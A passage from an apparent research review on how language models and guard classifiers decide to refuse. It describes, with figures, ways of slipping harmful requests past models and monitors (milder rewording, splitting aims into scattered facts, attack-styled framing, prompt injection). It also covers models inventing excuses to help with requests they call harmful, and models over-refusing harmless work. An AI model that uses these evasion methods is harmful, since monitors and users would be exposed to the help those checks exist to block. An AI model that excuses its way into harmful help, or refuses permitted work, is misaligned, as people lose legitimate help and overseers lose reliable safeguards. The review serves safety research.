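| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |

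Every monitor caught the refused requests more often than the answered ones. Severity could explain part of this, because the requests Gemma answers at any one wording level differ from those it refuses, and may be less serious. Karne therefore split the requests into eight categories of harm. Averaged over the four guards, the catch rate was higher for refused requests in every category, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88, though severity can still vary within a category.

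Comparing levels of wording gives better evidence because the underlying request stays the same. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions, 89% of the direct ones and 40% of the indirect ones. Across all three levels, it let 24% of prompts through, and Gemma answered 423. If the two failed independently, Qwen3Guard would have missed about 100 of those, but Karne's figures imply that it missed about 277. Within the indirect level alone, it would have missed about 205 by chance and actually missed 252. Most of the shared failures beyond those expected by chance therefore come from mild wording, which makes both the model and the guard less likely to stop a request.

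Adding monitors does little to fix a weakness they share. All seven together, still limited to flagging 1% of ordinary prompts, missed 184 of the 344 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone.

Karne also took a harm reading inside the networks by projecting their activations onto a harm direction. For the 344 requests, the reading inside Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1 standard deviations between the blunt version and the one Gemma answered. Gemma's reading fell by 3.8, though the units are not comparable between models. So when Gemma answered, its harm reading had typically fallen too. A probe that relies on the same information will tend to miss the same requests. The guards have no access to Gemma's activations, so the most likely explanation for their similar behaviour is that they too were trained mostly on openly worded harm.

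A lower reading could mean that the network measures bluntness, or that it correctly detects weaker evidence of harm. A steering experiment on Qwen3Guard helps distinguish these explanations. Karne computed the average shift in activations from indirect to blunt wording, then added half of it to the activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered, without changing the text. The share of requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 91%. Adding a random direction of the same size raised it to 28%.

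Karne then computed the shift from 450 harmless requests rewritten at the same three levels. Adding half of that shift raised the share to 70%, even though the shift came from harmless text. This result fits a shortcut based on bluntness and is hard to explain if the guard responds only to evidence of harm. However, Karne added the shift at eight layers at once, which may create activations that no real prompt would, and did not steer Gemma. The evidence for a shortcut is therefore stronger for this guard than for the model's refusals.

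### Benchmarks written in blunt language

Of the 647 original requests, Claude rated 335 as blunt, 298 as direct and only 14 as indirect. Tests built from these collections therefore contain almost no indirect requests, the kind that Gemma and its monitors handle worst.

*Intent Laundering* audited AdvBench and HarmBench and found the same bias. It distinguishes expressions that are alarming in any context, such as "steal", from those that are alarming only in some contexts. "Without getting caught" is one of the most common phrases in the two benchmarks, but each of its words is ordinary, so a list of alarming words like Kwon's could easily miss it.

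The audit also checked for near-duplicates, using a model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a similarity of at least 0.95 with another prompt, where 1 is a perfect match. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of a sample of 520 school maths problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% duplicated at the looser threshold, compared with 3.5% of its own comparison sample of maths problems.

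After merging prompts at a threshold of 0.9, the researchers had 207 AdvBench prompts left. Kwon's two harmful groups contained 240 AdvBench prompts in total, so at least 33 must have been near-repeats of others. The margin of error on Kwon's comparison is therefore probably wider than the group sizes suggest.

*Intent Laundering* also reports that ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, gave harmful answers to an average of 3.86% of AdvBench requests as written and 87.54% after the overt cues were removed.

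### Whether the milder request is still the same request

These results are evidence of a shortcut only if the mild version is the same request. Suppose 90 of every 100 people who ask bluntly how to forge a doctor's note intend to use one, but only 20 of every 100 who ask the story version do. A model that reasoned well about harm would answer the second group more readily. The mild version might also ask for less, so that a harmless answer would be enough.

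Karne gives good evidence that the mild versions usually got the help the original requests asked for, which counters the suggestion that they ask for less. Two automatic graders compared Gemma's answers with the original request, not the softened version. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people also judged a sample of 200 answers. One found that all 198 answers they rated gave the user a usable form of what the original asked for, and the other found the same for 194 of 200.

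This doesn't settle whether Gemma was wrong to answer. A locksmith's advice on opening a jammed front door is just as useful to a burglar, but the locksmith may still be right to give it.

Stated intent can justify a different answer. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. They argue that a model should help fully with the benign version, help cautiously with the ambiguous one, and refuse or redirect the malicious one. Karne's blunt versions can state malice that the indirect ones leave out. Some of the 344 changes may therefore be correct moves from refusal to cautious help, but cautious help should not produce answers that two graders call harmful.

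Wording also matters when the ambiguity stays the same. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 models each ambiguous request in five wordings meant to preserve its meaning. On average, 25% of these sets of five drew both safe and unsafe answers. Some of this variation may be noise, because many of the models ran at default settings, which can produce different replies to identical prompts. The automatic grader's harm scores also differed most from human ratings on the ambiguous prompts.

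In Karne's study, the large rise between direct and indirect wording could combine the effects of implication, fiction and length. The indirect version could use a story, and it was also the longest, with a median of 46 tokens against 20 for the direct version. Karne breaks the results down by source and by category of harm, but not by whether the request was framed as fiction.

Changing one word tests the effect of wording without adding a story or much length. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters on harmful prompts that the models refused. The researchers found the word that pushed a model's activations most strongly towards refusal and replaced it with a milder synonym. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 percentage points, so wording has an effect even without a story, though a much smaller one than in Karne's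 study.

The share of replies that a grader rated harmful rose by at most 4 percentage points, so most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers. Even these small edits may have changed the request. The replaced word usually named the harm, and for a quarter of the prompts a language model could not find a synonym that kept the meaning without suggesting harm. When it did find one, only language models checked whether the synonym kept the meaning.

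The most direct test of ambiguity is to show people the mild version by itself. Karne's annotators saw all three versions together, so they could use the blunt one to work out what the indirect one meant. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested the mild versions separately, using instructions for kitchen robots that kept the task the same and changed only the reason for it. In one case the user wants cream cheese in a bowl, and the mildest harmful version mentions only that the dog eats from that bowl and can't digest rich dairy.

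Annotators who did not know which version of an instruction they were reading saw harmful intent in 82% of the mildest harmful versions, 100% of the blunt ones and 10% of the harmless controls. The mild versions were therefore clear enough for most people, but three guard models flagged at most 6% of the mildest versions, compared with 92–98% of the blunt ones.

However, the gap between 82% and 6% exaggerates the guards' weakness. The annotators knew they were looking for harm and raised false alarms on 10% of the controls, while the guards' thresholds allowed false alarms on only 1% of ordinary chat prompts. Karne and Balaji also tried looser thresholds. At one that flagged 5 of the 51 controls, about the annotators' rate, WildGuard missed at most 18% of the mildest instructions used in the robot trials, about the same share as the annotators. Llama Guard 3 did worse. At its loosest setting,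 it flagged 2 of the 51 controls, and the robot still completed the task without a flag in 62% of trials with the mildest wording.

WildGuard can evidently detect much of the implied harm, but it scores mildly worded requests so much lower than blunt ones that they fall below a strict threshold. The robot models in this study cannot refuse, so the result applies only to guard models.

| Check | Objection it addresses | Who made it |
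|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with the original request | The mild version asks for less | Karne, with human raters; *Intent Laundering*, with a model judge that agreed with people on 90% of safety ratings |
| Show people the mild version alone | The mild version is too ambiguous | Karne and Balaji, for guards only |
| Reword without a fictional frame | Fiction changes the request | Zhang and colleagues, for single words |
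| Apply the same rewording to harmless requests | Bluntness is evidence of harm | Karne, for one guard only |

For refusals, the missing test is to show people Karne's indirect requests one at a time, keep only those in which they see the harm without a fictional frame, and recount Gemma's answers. The objection could explain the result only if this test removed nearly all of the 344 cases. If only a third remained, Gemma would still have answered about 115 recognisably harmful requests in milder wording after refusing all of them in blunt form.

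## Harm that the model has to infer

Karne's mildest requests imply their aim within a sentence or two. In a harder test, no single sentence contains the aim, and the model has to infer it by combining separate statements, as in the earlier example of a former partner's email account. Such a request contains little to trigger a shortcut that reacts to one alarming sentence, so a refusal is better evidence of harm reasoning.

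*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same harmful objectives in two forms, either stated outright in the text or left for the model to piece together. The models almost never fulfilled the stated objectives, but they fulfilled about half of those they had to infer.

### The same objective, stated or in pieces

Fu and colleagues took the first 100 requests in AdvBench. For the stated version, they inserted each request word for word. For the others, a language model split the request into two, three or four facts, none of which stated it in full. If the request were for a forged doctor's note, one fact might describe the layout of a clinic's letters and another the signature at the bottom. Every version ended with the same neutral instruction to describe the procedure the facts imply. In the longer versions,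 the researchers scattered the facts at random through passages from books.

A judge model compared each reply with the original request and scored it from 1 to 5. The safety ratio is the share of replies that scored below 5. A reply with prohibited content that doesn't directly fulfil the request scores 4 and counts as safe, so the ratio isn't quite a refusal rate. The table shows the average over the 15 models.

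| Version | What the model has to do | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Find the request | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two facts | Add them together | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three facts | Follow the references from each fact to the next | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four facts | Work out an unnamed idea that links them | 52% | 40% | 40% |

The largest drop in the ratio, from 100% to 60%, comes from replacing the request with two facts side by side. The extra inference steps in the last two rows lower it by only another 3 to 8 points.

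Models differ in when they fail. The next table averages the three split versions.

| Model | Split, no filler | Split, 64,000 tokens | Stated, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 52% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 40% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 15% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 16% | 91% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro fulfil most of the split objectives even without filler, but gpt-oss-120b handles the short versions well and fails mainly when it has to find the facts in a long text.

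Fu and colleagues repeated the test with all 520 AdvBench requests on three models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. The safety ratios at the three lengths were 100%, 97.9% and 97.4% for stated objectives, and 80.6%, 57.1% and 47.3% for split ones. Many AdvBench requests are near-duplicates, so a second repeat with 100 HarmBench requests is more informative. In that test, gpt-oss-20b scored 92% on stated objectives and 51–65% on split ones at 64,000 tokens.

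### Failing to infer or failing to refuse

Fu and colleagues tested whether models could put the facts together by replacing the harmful objectives with harmless ones from the same fields, split in the same way. Three models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash, worked out 95–100% of the harmless objectives at every length. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 5%, so each may be based on as few as 20 items.

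This control matters more for the safe replies than for the unsafe ones. A model that failed to combine the facts couldn't fulfil the original request, so its reply would look safe. The high accuracy on harmless objectives suggests that few of the safe replies resulted from this failure.

But a model can combine facts in a reply without working out what they are for. The splitting instructions asked for parts of the harmful answer and allowed specific technical details, so a model could sometimes fulfil the request by restating the facts in order. gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning suggests that this often happened. Fu and colleagues set the model to three levels of reasoning effort and classified its failures at 16,000 tokens.

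| Reasoning effort | Safe | Unsafe, harm not recognised | Unsafe despite a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 73% | 20% |
| Medium | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| High | 76% | 13% | 10% |

At low effort, nearly four in five unsafe replies followed reasoning in which the model never identified the objective as harmful. Most failures therefore seem to occur because the model doesn't recognize the harm. The claim that models infer harmful objectives but don't refuse them fits only a minority of failures.

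The stated and split versions differ in more than whether the model has to infer the objective. The stated version contains a blunt command from AdvBench, while the split versions contain factual statements. The split versions also supply much of the answer, so a reply tells the user less that is new. Adding one mild sentence that names the objective to the same facts would help separate these effects. If the safety ratio then rose to near 100%, the main problem would be that the split versions leave the objective unstated.

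A separate model flagged at least one fact as showing some sign of harm in 161 of the 300 sets of facts. A refusal of a split objective could therefore still be a reaction to a single suspicious fact.

More reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b most in long texts. With no filler, its safety ratio on split objectives rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high. At 64,000 tokens, it rose from 12% to 40% and then 63%. Longer reasoning may help because the model is more likely to state the implicit harmful aim in plain words, which even a shortcut based on wording could react to.

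### Training models to reason over a policy

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, the best-known way of training models to reason about safety. As *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains, the company first trained a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then fine-tuned the model on a model's recorded reasoning with the safety policy removed, the central step described earlier. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that could read the policy. Earlier methods used written policies only to produce training labels, so the model had to infer the rules from examples.

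In OpenAI's sample of o1's reasoning, the model had to infer the harm. A user had encoded a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher, and o1 decoded it, identified the illegal purpose, compared it with the policy and refused. OpenAI also reported that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks in StrongREJECT and at answering the safe prompts in XSTest. Refusing more readily would improve the first result but worsen the second, so it can't explain both. But o1 was also a stronger model in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the policy.

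Later attempts to transfer the method to smaller models have gone less well. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning written by larger ones. The smaller models learned to write safety reasoning, but whether it ended in a refusal depended partly on chance. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had drawn an unsafe reply on a single try drew safe replies more than half the time. The unsafe replies also tended to have activations closer to those of the model before training. Choosing the reply least like the original model's cut successful attacks by 28–35% on average across three benchmarks, though scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by 8% and 11%.

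Training on policy reasoning can also change how often a model refuses without making its refusals more accurate. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that training Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies, cut its compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 45.5%. Training gpt-oss-20b on the same data had the opposite effect, lowering over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% but raising harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%.

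### Recognising harm and helping anyway

Training on reasoning unrelated to safety can weaken refusals. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested models that developers had trained further on mathematics, science or code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's 313 requests before this training and to 60–95% afterwards. Yong and Bach set the threshold for harm at 2 on a five-point scale, so these rates include answers that Fu and colleagues would have counted as safe.

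In 20–60% of the harmful cases, the reasoning contained an excuse that the user had not offered, such as that the user might be a security tester or a novelist. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal, so a failure to recognise harm can't explain most of them.

When asked directly, the models also classified 95–99% of the StrongREJECT requests as unsafe. This is weak evidence that they recognize harm, because all the requests are harmful. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a better measure, the AUROC, which also requires harmless prompts. Seven reasoning models and six ordinary models scored almost perfectly, but only the reasoning models often gave harmful replies. The paper attributes these replies to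 a habit, learned from mathematics and code, of restating the problem and then solving it. Telling the models to consider harm first didn't reliably help. One model wrote that a request was unethical and illegal, then helped because the user had asked.

Yong and Bach measured the activations of one of the models they studied, s1.1-7B, along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. The model is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained further on 1,000 science and mathematics problems. This extra training had moved the model strongly towards compliance on harmful requests before it wrote any reasoning.

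They then tested the effect of the excuses by keeping the reasoning before each of 102 excuses and regenerating the sentence until it no longer contained one. The table shows how much each kind of sentence changed the two readings.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The excuse therefore changes the model's internal state, and the preceding text alone doesn't account for the change. This comparison measured activations rather than final answers. Steering the activations back towards perceived harmfulness after an excuse led to more refusals, which is evidence that the change affects answers too, but steering could also produce refusals that the model would not reach by itself. The timing may also differ between models, since *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes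 poorly aligned reasoning models whose internal refusal score stays high during reasoning and drops sharply at the end.

To repair the model, Yong and Bach added only 50 examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 science and mathematics problems and retrained it from the original Qwen version. It then refused more than 95% of requests on two safety benchmarks and kept its reasoning performance. Both benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so the model may just have become more likely to refuse requests in general.

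About 37% of the repaired model's safe replies still came after reasoning that contained an excuse. The same kind of sentence can therefore come before an answer in one model and before a refusal in another.

### What written reasoning proves

When a model writes that a request is harmful and then refuses, the written judgement may have caused the refusal. It may instead justify a decision the model had already made, or be a stock phrase it was trained to write whenever a prompt looks dangerous. A reader can't tell which from the text alone. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 reasoning traces and found that the role of some sentences depends on what follows. They treat a remark that something is illegal as caution if the model then refuses, and as an empty disclaimer if it then helps.

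Agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer, either. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured how often one was safe and the other unsafe. On ordinary StrongREJECT requests, the rate ranged from 0% for gpt-oss-20b to 26% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A high rate shows that the reasoning is a poor guide to the answer, but with a rate of 0%, the reasoning could equally be the cause of the answer, a justification for it, or a formula the model repeats.

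To help distinguish harm reasoning from attack-pattern detection, researchers can remove or reverse the written judgement and generate the answer again, and they can give the model a harmless prompt that contains a familiar cue.

| Role of the written judgement | After removing or reversing it | On a harmless prompt with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Cause, based on harm | Refusals change | The model judges the prompt harmless |
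| Justification | Refusals stay the same | The judgement matches a decision already made |
| Formula | Refusals may or may not change | The model calls the prompt harmful |

The first intervention alone can't rule out that the model's stated reason is a stock phrase, because a stock phrase may still affect what the model writes next. For example, In and colleagues trained models to write a sentence beginning "I think this instruction is harmful because" before refusing. That sentence might well cause the refusal even if an alarming word had triggered the sentence.

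Ri and colleagues ran a version of the first test on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They found places where the reasoning switched from supporting refusal to supporting help, or the reverse, and cut it just before and just after each switch. They then generated 100 answers from each version. If 97 answers were refusals with the earlier cut and 96 with the later one, the switch had made no real difference to the answers.

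Only 15–34% of the reasoning traces contained a swing, and 71–92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the answers. About three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already went one way. Among the swings with a significant effect, 87–98% moved the answers in the direction the text implied. With 100 answers on each side, the test could miss effects of up to about 14 percentage points when the model was evenly divided, but it can still rule out large effects for most swings.

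The decision was largely settled early in the reasoning. When Ri and colleagues kept only the first 20% of the reasoning, repeated answers to the same prompt nearly always agreed. Turning reasoning off left the majority decision unchanged for 70–97% of prompts. Where reasoning did change decisions, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. These results suggest that most of the written reasoning justifies the decision rather than causing it, though an early judgement could still be a cause.

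Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found a much larger effect when they replaced all of the model's reasoning. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had refused and steered the model away from refusal while it wrote new reasoning. Then they switched the steering off and gave the model this reasoning in place of its own. With only the reasoning changed, the model complied with 48% of the requests.

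Steering reversed 39% of the refusals when Yang and colleagues kept the original reasoning in place and 70% when they removed it. They did not edit individual judgements of harm, so any part of that reasoning could explain the difference, including a half-finished plan for answering.

The two studies are compatible. Written reasoning can change a model's answer, but without intervention it usually agrees with the answer the model was already likely to give. Split objectives may be an exception, because the model can't react to the aim until it has put the facts together. The rise from 12% to 63% for gpt-oss-120b suggests that reasoning affects the answer more in these cases, but neither study tested this by cutting or replacing the reasoning.

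For the formula, the best evidence comes from harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a version trained on STAR-1.

| Test | Original | Trained on STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety ratio, stated objectives | 72% | 100% |
| Safety ratio, split objectives | 34% | 55% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 1.6% | 36.4% |

After learning to reason about safety policies, the model fulfilled none of the stated harmful objectives and 45% of the split ones, but refused more than a third of the harmless prompts. A model that had learned to refuse alarming wording would produce this pattern. A model that had become readier to refuse in general could also produce it, since the safety ratio on split objectives rose too. But a model that had learned to judge harm from consequences should not have started refusing so many harmless prompts.

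## Harmless prompts that look like attacks

The harmless prompts in XSTest are short, plain questions that contain an alarming word or touch on a sensitive topic. A harmless prompt can also be written like an attack, as with the earlier request for a soup recipe inside a role-play frame. If a model refuses that prompt, the role-play frame is probably the reason, because the request itself gives no grounds for refusal. The most extreme refusals of this kind come from models trained to resist prompt injection.

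### Models trained to resist prompt injection

A prompt injection succeeds when a model follows commands that an attacker has planted in text it reads, such as a web page that a user wants summarised. Li and colleagues tested two defences that retrain the model. StruQ puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted text in separate fields, divided by reserved markers, and fine-tunes the model to prioritise the instruction field. SecAlign adds pairs of desirable and undesirable replies and trains the model to prefer the desirable one. The attacks in the training data mostly follow a few patterns, such as an order to override earlier instructions or a faked field marker, and tend to come late in the prompt.

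In training data like these, three cues could predict the label about as well as intent does: the attack's late position, its stock vocabulary and its narrow range of topics. Li and colleagues tested each cue on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using only harmless prompts.

To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, or from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The table shows how often each model failed to answer the first question and how often it failed to answer the second.

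| Model | Defence | MMLU, first | MMLU, second | GPQA, first | GPQA, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6% | 90% | 14% | 66% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34% | 4% | 50% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24% | 16% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62% | 14% | 34% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 90% | 6% | 74% |

Li and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer from it. By this measure, the undefended Mistral refused 24% of first GPQA questions, so the count evidently includes other failures too.

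The best-known figure, the rise from 4% to 90% for Llama 3 with StruQ, is the hardest to interpret. The Llama prompts put the second question in the field for untrusted text, where StruQ trains the model not to follow instructions, so skipping that question may be the intended behaviour. The Mistral prompts put both questions in the instruction field, so the rise from 2% to 90% with SecAlign is better evidence of a shortcut.

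Li and colleagues also describe the rows for the undefended models inconsistently, in one place as results for questions asked one at a time. If that description is right, part of the rise could come from asking two questions at once, but the gap between first and second questions within each defended model doesn't depend on those rows. In a follow-up with five questions per prompt, the undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

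So position clearly matters, at least for Mistral. It is less clear whether the model treats later text as suspicious, because a model that had only learned to carry out the first instruction and stop would produce the same results.

### Trigger words and unfamiliar topics

For the second cue, Li and colleagues planned to insert a word that is common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", into a harmless prompt. A control version would get a technical word of similar length and the same part of speech. They report that the control words did not raise refusals, but give no figures for this in their tables. In the closest substitute, they took 113 harmless prompts that each contained three trigger words and removed those words. The table shows how often five guard models wrongly flagged harmless prompts.

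| Guard model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 14% | 54% | 24% |
| Lakera Guard | 9% | 59% | 48% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7% | 12% | 2% |
| FMOPS | 65% | 87% | 79% |
| Deepset | 66% | 88% | 87% |

Li and colleagues say that a single trigger word increases false refusals by up to 50%. That figure seems to come from Lakera Guard, whose false alarm rate rises by 49 percentage points from the first column to the second. But the two columns contain different prompts, and those in the second had three trigger words each. Removing the words lowered Lakera Guard's rate by only 11 points, so most of the gap must come from something else about the prompts. ProtectAI's rate fell by 30 points, which is good evidence that the words themselves affect that guard's decisions.

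The retrained models give weaker evidence because Li and colleagues tested classification rather than refusal, asking for a yes-or-no answer on whether each prompt was an injection. Llama 3 wrongly classified 8 of the 113 prompts as injections with no defence, 14 with StruQ and 18 with SecAlign. For Mistral, the numbers were 3, 17 and 0.

The third cue is topic. A fair test would compare harmless prompts on topics the defence data covered with harmless prompts on topics it left out. Li and colleagues instead report average accuracy on MMLU, GPQA and 30 competition mathematics problems, with no familiar topics for comparison. For Llama 3, average accuracy fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. For Mistral, it fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign.

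They describe these figures as results for single questions. But three of the four figures for defended models match, to within rounding, the averages over both positions in the two-question test, so the apparent topic effect is probably the position effect counted again. On first questions alone, MMLU accuracy fell by 8 to 16 points across the four defended models. The training caused this drop, but nothing links it to unfamiliar topics.

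Of the three biases, then, position has the strongest support, trigger words have good support for some guard models, and topic has very little.

### Do these shortcuts carry over to ordinary refusals?

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that the results depend heavily on the defence. Li and Zhao gave the same kinds of model 61 harmless pieces of technical text, for example about overriding timeout settings. Without a defence, Llama 3 8B and Mistral refused none of them. With StruQ, Llama refused 70.5% and Mistral 54.5%. With SecAlign, Llama refused 24.6% and Mistral 36.1%.

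The Llama versions also became worse at refusing real attacks. Li and Zhao wrote 289 attacks that avoided the usual trigger words, for example by encoding the command or wrapping it in a story. Undefended Llama 3 refused 82.7% of them, compared with 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. A model that follows the "refuse on the cue" rule would make both kinds of mistake.

Some of the damage has nothing to do with attack signatures, though. Li and Zhao also had the models carry out 97 tasks with tools such as email and banking software. At the first step, before any outside text had appeared, the SecAlign models refused to act on 46–47% of tasks, compared with 1% or fewer for the undefended models. The SecAlign models had no attack-like text to react to, so their training must have made them less willing or able to use tools in general.

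Meta SecAlign, a later version of the defence that Meta trained on Llama 3.1 8B, showed neither problem. It refused no tasks at the first step and 0.2% of harmless texts, compared with 0.6% for the model it started from. Li and Zhao must have used more than 61 texts here to get rates that low. Training against injection evidently doesn't have to produce these shortcuts.

A more basic reason not to apply the results to ordinary refusals is that an injection defence teaches a model whose instructions to follow, while refusal training teaches it which requests to turn down. An injection can be harmless, such as a planted command to write a poem, and a user can make a harmful request without any injection, such as asking for a forged doctor's note. A defended model that skips the second exam question may therefore have misjudged who asked it, or which part of the prompt counts as a task, without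 judging the question harmful.

The training data differ as well. Ordinary refusal training covers many kinds of harm, and developers mix it with many everyday instructions, including long prompts and prompts with several parts. A rule such as "ignore whatever comes second" would fail on many of these. Role-play frames and orders to drop the rules are more plausible shortcuts for an ordinary chat model, and testing for them requires placing them around harmless requests.

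### The harmless half of WildJailbreak

WildJailbreak, the dataset with all four kinds of prompt, includes a large set of harmless prompts that look like attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes how the dataset's developers first collected the tactics that real people use to get around safeguards. They took about 16,850 attack prompts from two public logs of chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 identify the tactics in each. They grouped the resulting 105,438 examples into 5,688 distinct tactics.

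They then had GPT-4 and Mixtral rewrite plain harmless prompts using randomly selected common tactics. One resulting prompt asks, in coded language, why left-handed people might face bias in some industries, and assures the model that it need not follow its existing protocols.

A rewriting model can accidentally make a prompt harmful, so the developers ran every prompt through a classifier and kept those it rated low-risk. For the test set, they kept only 210 prompts, each of which at least three people had judged harmless. Refusing one of these is therefore fairly clearly a mistake about the request.

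*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) reports WildJailbreak results for four large models, and *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* reports them for two small ones. The table shows how often each model refused the harmless prompts and how often it complied with the harmful ones.

| Model | Refused, harmless prompts | Attack succeeded, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29% | 10% |
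| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 74% |

A model that responded only to framing would refuse both halves at the same rate, and none of these models comes close to that. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, refused 90% of the harmful prompts and 29% of the harmless ones. The content of the request clearly has a large effect, but this doesn't show that the model reasoned about consequences, because the two halves differ in subject as well as in harm. K2-V2 70B, the model from the opening section that refused nearly every prompt in attack style, comes nearest to following a pure framing rule.

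The fewer harmless prompts a model in the table refused, the more harmful ones it failed to refuse. This pattern would be expected if the models separate harmful from harmless requests about equally well and differ mainly in how suspicious a request must look before they refuse it. They probably differ in accuracy too, but the pattern suggests that this threshold explains much of the variation.

How often a model refuses these prompts also depends on its instructions, and instructions that reduce its compliance with harmful prompts can make it refuse more harmless ones. The figures above for the four large models come from a short instruction to help or clearly refuse. When Thomas and colleagues added five worked examples with reasons, Gemini's compliance with harmful prompts fell from 74% to 9%, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 1% to 19%. When they told DeepSeek to weigh a set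 of values first, its compliance with harmful prompts fell from 69% to 11%, and its refusals of harmless ones rose from 1% to 31%.

These rates don't show how much the framing adds, because some of the underlying requests touch on sensitive topics and might be refused even in plain form. *Self-Mined Hardness* allows a rough estimate from a second collection, WildGuardMix, which includes both plain and attack-styled harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 4.5% of the plain prompts and 20.2% of the attack-styled ones. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rates were 5.1% and 21.8%. The gap of about 16 percentage points reflects attack styling and anything else that differs between the two sets. Refusal rates also depend heavily on training. Fine-tuning these two models only on harmful attacks pushed their refusals of attack-styled harmless prompts above 70%, as a later section discusses.

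All six models are from 2024 or 2025. The 2026 system cards, which developers publish with new models, mostly describe over-refusal by comparing models. Anthropic says Opus 5's over-refusal rate on harmless requests is among the lowest of any recent model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model improves on GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. As with o1's results, a model can't improve on both just by becoming more or less ready to refuse, but the gain is little evidence about how the model treats attack signatures unless the harmless requests contained them.

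### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

Researchers wrote the WildJailbreak prompts to look suspicious, but ordinary security work also produces suspicious-looking prompts, because defenders have to discuss attacks. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The students used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024.

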